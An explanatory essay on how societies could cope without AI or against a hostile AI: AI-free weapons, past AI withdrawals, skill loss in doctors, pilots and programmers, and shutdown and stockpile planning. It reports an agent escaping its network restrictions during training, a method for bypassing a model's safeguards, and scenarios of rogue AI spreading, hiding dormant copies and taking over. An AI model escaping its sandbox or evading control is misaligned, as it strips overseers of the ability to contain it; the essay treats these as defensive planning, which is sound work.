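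It is also unclear whether Maven made strikes more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the system's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction. It found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The rise may have had other causes, and Maven has changed a lot since then.

A fallback against an AI defector might need far less targeting than a war with Iran, because data centers, power stations and cable landing sites do not move. Officers can keep the coordinates on paper and check them once or twice a year, much as Norsk Hydro's staff in Hamburg could rely on a months-old list of spare parts. Manual targeting would fail first against moving targets, such as drones defending these sites.

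### Jamming also pushes armies toward AI

A pilot who flies an attack drone by remote control needs a radio link for video and commands. If jamming cuts the link just before impact, the drone usually misses. To prevent this, drone makers in Ukraine have added programs that recognize the target and steer the last stretch without the pilot. Jamming can therefore lead an army to rely more on AI, and it also prevents the pilot from calling the drone back if the program has picked the wrong target.

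Patt concluded from Excalibur that the Pentagon should update its weapons' software much faster. As evidence, he said that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% efficiency, while those that had to wait for companies struggled to reach 20%. His advice is sound against a human enemy, but against an AI defector, each update is also a chance for hostile code to get in. The pressure to update every few weeks also makes it tempting to have AI both write and check the code.

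Fiber-optic drones avoid jamming without AI. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin glass cable behind them. The cable carries video and commands that jammers can't block, so a person stays in control until impact. The spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break, which limits the drones' range.

### Which weapons a fallback needs

A weapon can be free of AI and still depend on computers, which matters if the AI has turned hostile.

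| Kind | Examples | If the AI is absent | If the AI is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No software | sextant, unguided shell with a mechanical fuze | works | works, if people can aim it and find the target |
| Conventional software | Excalibur, Storm Shadow, GPS receiver | works | may fail through jamming, altered code or false target data |
| AI | target-recognizing drone, Maven | fails if the model runs elsewhere; may work if it is on board | unsafe to rely on |

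Weapons with conventional software are an adequate backup if an AI supplier withdraws its models or a data center loses power. They are far more accurate than weapons without software, so an army that gave them up to prepare for AI defection would be weaker against human enemies, the more familiar danger.

Among weapons that run conventional software, the safest against a hostile AI are those that take no outside signals after launch and whose code people have kept offline. A missile that navigates by tracking its own motion and using a stored map can nearly meet this standard, if people loaded the map and the coordinates from copies that the AI never touched. An army would still want some weapons with no software at all, in case the AI had reached the code years earlier. These weapons need not match the guided arsenal. Howitzers that can hit a known building from about 15 miles away would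 be a meaningful reserve, provided that the crews have optical sights and printed firing tables, and regularly fire live rounds using only those.

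## What happened when AI systems were suddenly withdrawn

Armies and most companies rarely test how they would manage without AI. But governments and AI developers have cut off AI systems at short notice several times since 2023, and each occasion was in effect an unplanned drill. Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from everyone, the US Defense Department moved to drop Anthropic as a supplier, and OpenAI stopped much of the work of its most capable models. Only OpenAI's pause followed misbehavior by an AI system, and the company could still switch that system off.

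### Italy without ChatGPT, spring 2023

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's public release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*), and OpenAI blocked Italian users with essentially no notice. On April 12, the Garante listed what the company had to change by the end of the month (Garante privacy, 2023, *ChatGPT*), and access returned on April 28.

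Programmers in neighboring countries kept ChatGPT, so economists could use them for comparison. They took their data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and which records the time of every change. The calculation is simple in outline:

effect of the ban = (change in Italy) − (change in the comparison countries)

This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the Easter holiday, but it assumes that Italian output would otherwise have followed the same trend as output in the other countries.

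An early study found that the ban halved software releases by some Italian programmers for two working days, but did not clearly change broader measures of activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. Releases are finished versions of a program that other people can install, and they fell only among users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. About 2.4% of those users published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered that by about 1.2 percentage points. After two working days, the difference was no longer detectable. Because a release is easy to postpone for a few days, the drop may reflect delays rather than lost work.

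Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample and looked at the four working days before and after the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed users for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended, and used France and Portugal for comparison.

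| Study | Users | Time without ChatGPT | Overall output | Less experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | 4 working days | no clear change | about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | 4 weeks | down 6.4% | down 15.2% |

The studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that losing ChatGPT may have helped them, either because ChatGPT in 2023 gave many wrong answers that beginners could not spot or just because it distracted them. In Bonabi's data, beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, while more experienced users never had a significant drop in output.

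Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window. Their weekly estimates don't fit that explanation well, because the largest fall, about 8%, came in the first week of the ban, which both studies covered. The two teams also used different measures of output and different cutoffs for who counted as a beginner. It is unclear which of these differences matters, and the effect on beginners remains unsettled.

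Even the 6.4% figure is an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. Nobody knows what share of them used it, but if it was a third, and users and non-users were otherwise equally productive, the loss among users was about 19%, a retained capacity of 0.81.

The ban also seems to have hurt financial analysts' work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. An earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reported that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by about 9%. The paper's subject suggests that this figure refers to share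 prices. If so, it isn't a measure of lost production, since investors may have been guessing at future regulation.

All of this evidence comes from an early period, when people depended on AI only lightly. They typed questions into a web page and copied the answers into their work by hand. When the page became unavailable, their own skills were at most four months out of practice, and no company had yet built its operations around the product.

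### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. On Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both. The order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), cites an Axios headline that put the notice at 90 minutes.

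The order covered foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. American security teams therefore lost a tool that the government had not meant to take from them. Anyone who plans for a partial shutdown of AI should expect this sort of spillover, at least until providers can separate their users quickly. (Congress had no law on stopping AI systems at the time, though a member introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" the next month.)

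The government was concerned about a method Amazon researchers had found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Access then returned in stages. On June 26, the government let a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The group included around 100 organizations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, though customers who used it through other companies' cloud services may have waited longer.

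No public study seems to have measured how those two weeks affected defenders, and no utility or security company is known to have reported an intrusion that Mythos 5 would have prevented. This is only weak evidence that the withdrawal did no harm. If a team found a flaw on June 30 that it would otherwise have found on June 15, the delay would leave no trace unless an attacker used the flaw in between. Even then, the company attacked might not know or might not say.

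The disruption may have been modest. Most Fable 5 customers could go back to whatever they had used the previous Monday. About 50 organizations had been using an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, since April, and they may have kept it because the order named only the two newer models. Anthropic also said that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had used as their test. But Anthropic was arguing for the ban's removal when it made that comparison, which covered only a handful of flaws rather than all of a security team's work.

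The withdrawal also took Fable 5 away from attackers. If an AI defender turned on its users, the defenders would lose their tool while the attacker kept its abilities, so June 2026 was an easier test in that respect too.

### The Pentagon's phase-out

The Defense Department gave itself much more time, six months, to stop using Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the deadline during a dispute over the terms on which the military could use them. In March 2026 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation that News Anyway describes as generally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. One judge paused the designation, but on April 8 an appeals court refused to suspend it in the other case. The department's staff therefore had to prepare for a removal that might not last.

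To replace a language model inside a working system, engineers have to rewrite the instructions they tuned to the old model, test the new model on cases with known answers, and get it approved for classified networks. Users then have to learn where it makes mistakes. Maven's language models all came from Anthropic. If removing them undid the whole fivefold gain that one official credited to them, retained capacity would be 0.2 until a substitute was ready.

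A six-month changeover is meant to avoid testing whether that is right. The department can run the old and new models side by side and switch when the new one is good enough. This is sensible management, so the phase-out mostly tests how hard it is to change suppliers.

### OpenAI's pause, September 2026

OpenAI's pause affected its own work. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within days that it would also pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training, and tool use means letting it act through other software, for example by executing code or browsing the web.

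The Associated Press described this as a pause in training OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date. Press reports up to early October did not mention the pause ending.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to what a company would do if it suspected an AI system of turning on its users. It also shows that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work on its own initiative. But so far it provides almost no evidence of how much OpenAI depends on these systems, because the company has not said how much its researchers got done without them. It could probably work this out from its records by comparing how many experiments its teams finished in the weeks before the pause and during it.

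### Did people simply switch to another AI?

The four cases roughly measure how easily one AI supplier can replace another, but there is little data showing that users in all four moved to other AI systems.

In Italy, the clearest response was an effort to regain access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the expected level on a 100-point index. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. The economists thought the time spent on these workarounds might explain the brief fall in releases.

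It is less clear whether Italians also moved to rival products. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues contradict this, dating Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, remained available.

Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers had switched to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Output fell 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second, which they interpreted as no evidence of switching. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so the test can't show whether developers switched.

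Some people apparently did go without AI. Bertomeu and colleagues checked analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. This is probably the best evidence from the four cases about working with less AI, but it covers only one profession for a few weeks in 2023. There seem to be no public data on what users did instead after the 2026 withdrawals.

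It is a plausible guess that users mostly switched to other AI systems in 2026, but this was only partly true in Italy. In all four cases, other AI systems were still available, and users had colleagues, customers and suppliers who still had theirs. The cases therefore can't show what happens when everyone loses all AI systems at once.

### What a drill would have to measure

A drill could separate the two kinds of loss by comparing three conditions. In a hypothetical example, a security team handles 100 alerts a day, and its minimum service is 50.

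| Condition | Alerts handled per day | Retained capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal work | 100 | 1 |
| Main AI withdrawn, a rival's AI available | 90 | 0.9 |
| No AI at all | 40 | 0.4 |

Without any AI, this team would fall below its minimum service on the first day and build up a backlog of 60 alerts a day, or 1,200 after 20 days. If it could then handle 120 alerts a day with the AI back, it would need another 60 days to catch up. However, researchers who studied the team during a withdrawal like the one in June 2026 would see a 10% loss and might reasonably call it resilient.

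The drill should run for weeks, because people can postpone a lot of work for a day or two. The organizers should choose at random which teams lose AI first, and record beforehand how much each person uses it, so that non-users do not dilute the result as they did in Italy. They need to count mistakes as well as output, and to check that no AI is still in use. Staff may use it on their own phones, and it may be running unnoticed inside an email filter or a supplier's ordering system.

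Taking AI away from a hospital or a power company for weeks could hurt people. The organizers of such a test can limit the danger by leaving the AI running where only they can see its output. They can then step in if the staff miss something serious, and afterward count what the staff missed. This works only while the organizers trust the AI, so the test prepares staff to work without AI but not to deal with a hostile system.

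Outside help would still make a single company's result look too good. In a more realistic trial, all the organizations that keep one town running would give up AI in the same week, including its water company, hospital, pharmacies and fuel depot.

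## Human skills that fade when AI does the work

A town that gave up AI for a week would depend on whoever still knew how to do the work, and those people might struggle. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The operators mostly watch, so they get no practice at the hardest part of their job, which is taking over when something goes wrong.

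Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and he has no feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

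The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later operators would not have. If 8% of a utility's operators left each year, and everyone hired after the AI arrived learned the job with it, 43% of the staff would have experience of running the plant without AI after ten years, and 19% after twenty. The real share would probably fall faster, because older operators retire first.

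### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterward the centers used the AI on some days but not others, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

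In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after it, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Around the same time, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its screening program. This let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra work might explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier rate. Something besides a loss of unaided skill, such as a change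 in the patients, may have lowered both rates, although the fall in unaided detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that relying on the AI had made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they knew the AI was gone for good.

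A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
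| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Unaided results did not change significantly for either the experienced or the less experienced Norwegian doctors. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment. The figures for the experienced Norwegians are compatible with a change in the odds ranging from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a modest decline is possible. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. Three of the less experienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

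*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) likewise reports no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese center with AI in half its examination units. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The Polish study is weak evidence that AI has already made doctors worse, but it is a good reason to keep measuring how well they perform without it.

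### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation, which was conventional software. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying.

The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft. When they flew into an airport using no autopilot and no display showing them how to steer, they left their assigned course only once in 48 assignments, although just two of the 16 said they ever practiced flying that way.

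The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer that tracks the route. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Four did not set the final course printed on their charts, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the warnings. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, which still worked. Twelve followed the faulty one until they had strayed from their altitude. Operators would face a similar problem if an AI system gave them false readings. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instruments did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

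Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They describe an experiment, published in 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' well-learned handling skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

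If the same is true of other work, a water company's operators may still know how to turn a valve long after forgetting which one to turn. Most of a drill should therefore cover diagnosis and the order of steps, and it should include faults that the staff have not seen before.

### Programmers who learned less

Those pilots had learned to fly before the automation took over. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something for the first time. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task that required an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) and randomly assigned some an AI assistant. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

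The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts. Anthropic, which ran the study and sells AI coding tools, acknowledged that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill.

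In a later experiment, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did a programming task, then took a quiz about their work and a second quiz 48 hours later. Students with AI got better grades on the task (89% against 69%) but scored lower on both the first quiz (41% against 53%) and the second (39% against 52%). Because the gap barely changed, the AI users seem to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

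*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect in reading comprehension. People whose AI had just been taken away solved fewer test problems than people who never had it (76% versus 89%) and skipped more.

By contrast, in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with AI did about as well when tested without it as other beginners did, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. The AI's design may also matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI made high-school students do worse at mathematics when they later worked without it, while a tutoring version that guided them largely avoided this harm.

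### Why drills are only part of the answer

An organization can lose a skill because trained people get worse at it, because new people never learn it, or because the organization abolishes the jobs of the people who have it. Drills work well only for trained people who are out of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this kind of loss as the most visible and, in principle, the easiest to repair, since the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced.

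Someone who has never run a plant without AI has no earlier skill to refresh. A practice day can teach her a procedure, but she may need months of ordinary work to learn what a normal day looks like and notice when something is wrong. Bainbridge warned that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom if they don't also practice it. Newcomers therefore need a long period of real work without AI, ideally before they start using it.

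AI-free exams might give people a reason to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggest AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to the rosters of two contests that ban AI. But the people in those contests may already have been using AI to learn instead of to avoid the work.

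Drills can't replace people who have left. If a water company needs 40 people to run its pumps by hand and has kept 12, it will be 28 short however well it trains them. Norsk Hydro could call on retired workers in 2019, but a company that has been automated for forty years will have few retirees who remember the manual work.

### Practice schedules and what they cost

Aviation rules limit how long a pilot may go without using a skill. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they are to fly on instruments, which demands more thinking. Airline pilots also return regularly to simulators to rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face, such as an engine failure during takeoff. Many airlines let pilots switch off some of the automation on ordinary flights to keep in practice.

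Armed forces use frequent tests and routine practice to maintain skills, as the US Navy now does with celestial navigation on ocean crossings. But people can cheat on written tests. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana had been involved in cheating on monthly proficiency exams. Their commanders had treated perfect scores as a condition for promotion. Cheating is harder when an examiner watches the crew do the job.

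Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She pointed out that the most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

How often people need to practice depends on the task. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months is too long a gap for complex procedures. But Boet and colleagues (2011), whom Casner and colleagues cite, found that doctors retained the skills for a complex medical procedure for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. Nobody seems to have established how quickly operators lose the ability to run a power grid or a water system without AI, so a utility would have to test its own staff at different intervals.

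Suppose a utility gives each of its 1,000 operators five practice days a year. That is 5,000 person-days, or about 2% of their working time if they work 220 to 250 days a year. This equals the work of 20 to 23 full-time employees, not counting trainers and simulators. Spreading the days out, at about one every ten weeks, keeps each gap well under four months. Holding all five in one week would leave the operators without practice for the other 51.

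Keeping 100 jobs that the AI has made unnecessary would take 22,000 to 25,000 person-days a year, four to five times as much as the drills. A part-time reserve would take less time. Members of the US National Guard traditionally train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, about 38 days, while holding other jobs. On similar terms, 100 former operators would need about 3,800 person-days a year. However, their new employers might want them in the same emergency, so the utility would need an agreement in advance.

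### Which skills can go

Losing an old skill often does no harm, as with starting a car with a hand crank, which few drivers can now do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people working with AI are often more capable than before, and weighs the limited field evidence of deskilling against many contrary findings on earlier technologies. Practice also takes time away from other work. If a hospital made its doctors rehearse everything they might have to do without AI, it would see fewer patients every week to prepare for an emergency that might never come.

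This argument is strong when the tool that replaces a skill is simple and easy to replace. If a calculator breaks, its owner can buy another. The argument is weaker when the tool is an AI system that could fail everywhere at once.

One way to decide which skills to keep practicing is to compare how long people can go without the function before grave harm begins with how long it would take to relearn the skill or bring in a replacement that needs no AI. If harm would come first, somebody should keep practicing. The times below are rough illustrations.

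| Skill | Grave harm begins after | Time to relearn or replace | Keep practicing for an AI failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running a city's pumps on site | a day | months | yes |
| Recognizing a false reading from a water-quality sensor | hours | months | yes |
| Calculating a payroll | weeks | days | no |
| Finding small adenomas without AI | years | months | no |

By this test, the best-known medical example of deskilling would not justify emergency drills, because adenomas usually take years to become cancer. Hospitals may still want to preserve the skill for everyday care, but they would do better to spend their drill days on emergency surgery and intensive care.

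Relearning a skill also requires somebody or something to learn from. The Navy could revive celestial navigation because another academy had never stopped teaching it. An organization that lets a skill lapse should therefore keep a printed manual for it and know a few people who can teach it. If the only remaining teacher is an AI system, people must keep practicing the skill.

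## Shutting down AI everywhere, and the stockpiles that would require

People would need many of these skills at once if governments switched off AI everywhere. They might want to do this if an AI defector had copied itself around the world and nobody knew which computers were still safe. Researchers have begun to study how such a shutdown might work, but have paid much less attention to how people would eat during it.

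### RAND's three options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, assesses three last resorts against an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic danger. It considers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most violent option is to set off nuclear weapons in space. Each burst sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines far below. Vermeer estimated that a strong pulse over the whole contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 bursts, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Data centers might still survive, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse. Nobody can find out how much damage the pulse would do without trying it. The attack could cripple power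 grids while the AI restored itself from backups. Other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the option may not be viable.

A global internet shutdown would hinder an AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies. But the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Vermeer thought it physically impossible to disconnect all of it quickly enough to help. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic might be feasible for a while, but it would require controlling many organizations, a lot of them abroad, and a capable AI might find other routes. People would lose services that depend on the internet, including parts of finance, public safety and industrial control. Responders would still have to hunt down the AI's copies without using the internet.

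The third option is to release specialized AI tools that either remove the defector from computers or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thought these more likely to work than the other two options, and they would do less damage, but they are hypothetical. A tool under tight human control may be too weak to win, and loosening that control enough for it to win may create a second defector. A government that has stopped trusting AI would have little reason to choose this option.

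Vermeer's pessimism applies to one country acting alone and in a hurry. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers. He also expected that planning with other countries beforehand would make better responses possible.

### Four runs of a robot insurgency

RAND also had people play through such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. About 50 people played the American president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

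In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

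The players' first problem was that the best responses to a Chinese attack and an AI attack were incompatible. They wanted to mobilize against China if it had attacked, but to get its help immediately if an AI had. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

In every run the players tried to shut down infected machines and cut vital infrastructure off from the attack. They had no list of what to unplug first, and they doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown. Once they knew they were fighting an AI, they wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone networks,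 so they had no trusted way to organize any of this. In two runs the players debated whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, but they did not agree.

Some players in every run also wanted more AI for cyberdefense, which would deepen the dependence that had put them in this position.

The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would ask for in the first hours, but they didn't test whether the requested backups would work, because no player had to operate one. The designers also chose a scenario in which the AI had already spread everywhere, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

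### Gruetzemacher's classes of containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers responses more drastic than unplugging one machine but less drastic than setting off a nuclear weapon. It starts with what an AI needs to operate at global scale: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Containment means taking some of these away, and the paper divides the ways of doing so into three classes.

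| Class | What people shut down | Main harm from the shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | at most one data center | local |
| 1 | groups of data centers, parts of the network, robots | broken supply chains, large economic losses |
| 2 | power and production over wide areas | loss of medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people |

Gruetzemacher's rule is to choose the class whose containment would cause about as much damage as the incident threatens. He recommends different responses to accidents and attacks. If AI systems are accidentally interacting too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Against an adversary, officials should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class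 2, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

Containment does not get rid of the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that a defector might hide dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices and revive them when people reconnect the network. A shutdown therefore has to last until people find the copies or replace the equipment, and nobody can say in advance whether that will take a week or a year.

He recommends two kinds of resilience. The first keeps control recoverable, for example through physical shutdown switches at power stations that no hacker could override, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorization. The second makes a shutdown survivable, so that leaders who need to order one are not too afraid of the consequences. He argues that this would also help to deter an AI from trying to take over. His priorities here are food, medicine and power, but he gives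 no figures for how much of anything a country should store.

The RAND works and Gruetzemacher's paper are less independent than they look, because Vermeer helped write the report on the exercises and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's assessment.

### What people would need

A great deal depends on whether the power stays on.

| Need | AI and networks off, power on | Power off as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
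| Water | staff who can run the pumps on site | fuel for the pumps; filled containers at home |
| Food | deliveries from a fixed list | stores near towns, and a way to cook |
| Fuel | a manual system for deciding who gets it | generators or hand pumps at filling stations |
| Medicine | printed lists of patients and doses | refrigerators with their own generators |
| Payments | cash, or cards that work offline | cash, or free rations |
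| Records | paper copies | paper copies |
| Communication | broadcast radio, and two-way radio for officials | the same, with batteries and generators |
| Transformers | nothing extra | spares, if a pulse or an attacker has destroyed some |

Grain is the easiest of these to calculate. Aid agencies plan emergency rations around 2,100 kilocalories a day, and a kilogram of grain contains about 3,500, so one person needs 0.6 kilograms a day:

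0.6 kg × 1,000,000 people × 30 days = 18,000,000 kg, or 18,000 tonnes

This assumes that people eat the whole grain. Milling it into white flour would lose roughly a quarter of it. People also need fat, protein and vitamins, though most healthy adults can survive a month of dull food.

Finland is unusual in having kept large reserves after the Cold War. Its government has long aimed to store at least six months of the grain that Finns normally eat. A reserve of that size would last 67 days if Finns had nothing else to eat, because they normally get most of their calories from other food. Each eats only about 80 kilograms of grain a year, so six months' worth for 5.6 million people is about 224,000 tonnes. Living on grain alone, they would eat 3,360 tonnes a day.

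Norway, which has about as many people as Finland, gave up its state grain reserve in the early 2000s and began to rebuild one in 2024, with a goal of 82,500 tonnes by about 2029. The government described this as three months' consumption, but by the same arithmetic it would last 25 days if people ate nothing else. Sweden had also dismantled most of its stores. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it has begun to plan new ones, starting with grain in the north. It also asks households to keep a week's supplies.

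Animal feed could extend these reserves a lot. Finland usually harvests well over two million tonnes of grain a year, much of it barley and oats for livestock. If the shutdown came in autumn, the harvest would hold more than a year of calories for everyone, provided that people could collect and mill it and were willing to slaughter most of the animals.

Nobody could store water on this scale. At 15 liters a day, a common minimum in disaster relief, a million people need 450,000 tonnes in 30 days, which is 25 times the weight of their grain. Storing fuel for the pumps makes more sense. Suppose the water company supplies 150 liters per person a day, because its pipes work badly at very low flow. If pumping and treatment take half a kilowatt-hour per 1,000 liters, and a generator burns 0.3 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a month's water for a million people takes 675,000 liters of diesel,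 which about 20 large tanker trucks could carry.

Many rich countries already have fuel reserves. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports. But some of that is crude oil, which trucks can't use until a refinery has processed it, and refineries need electricity and working controls.

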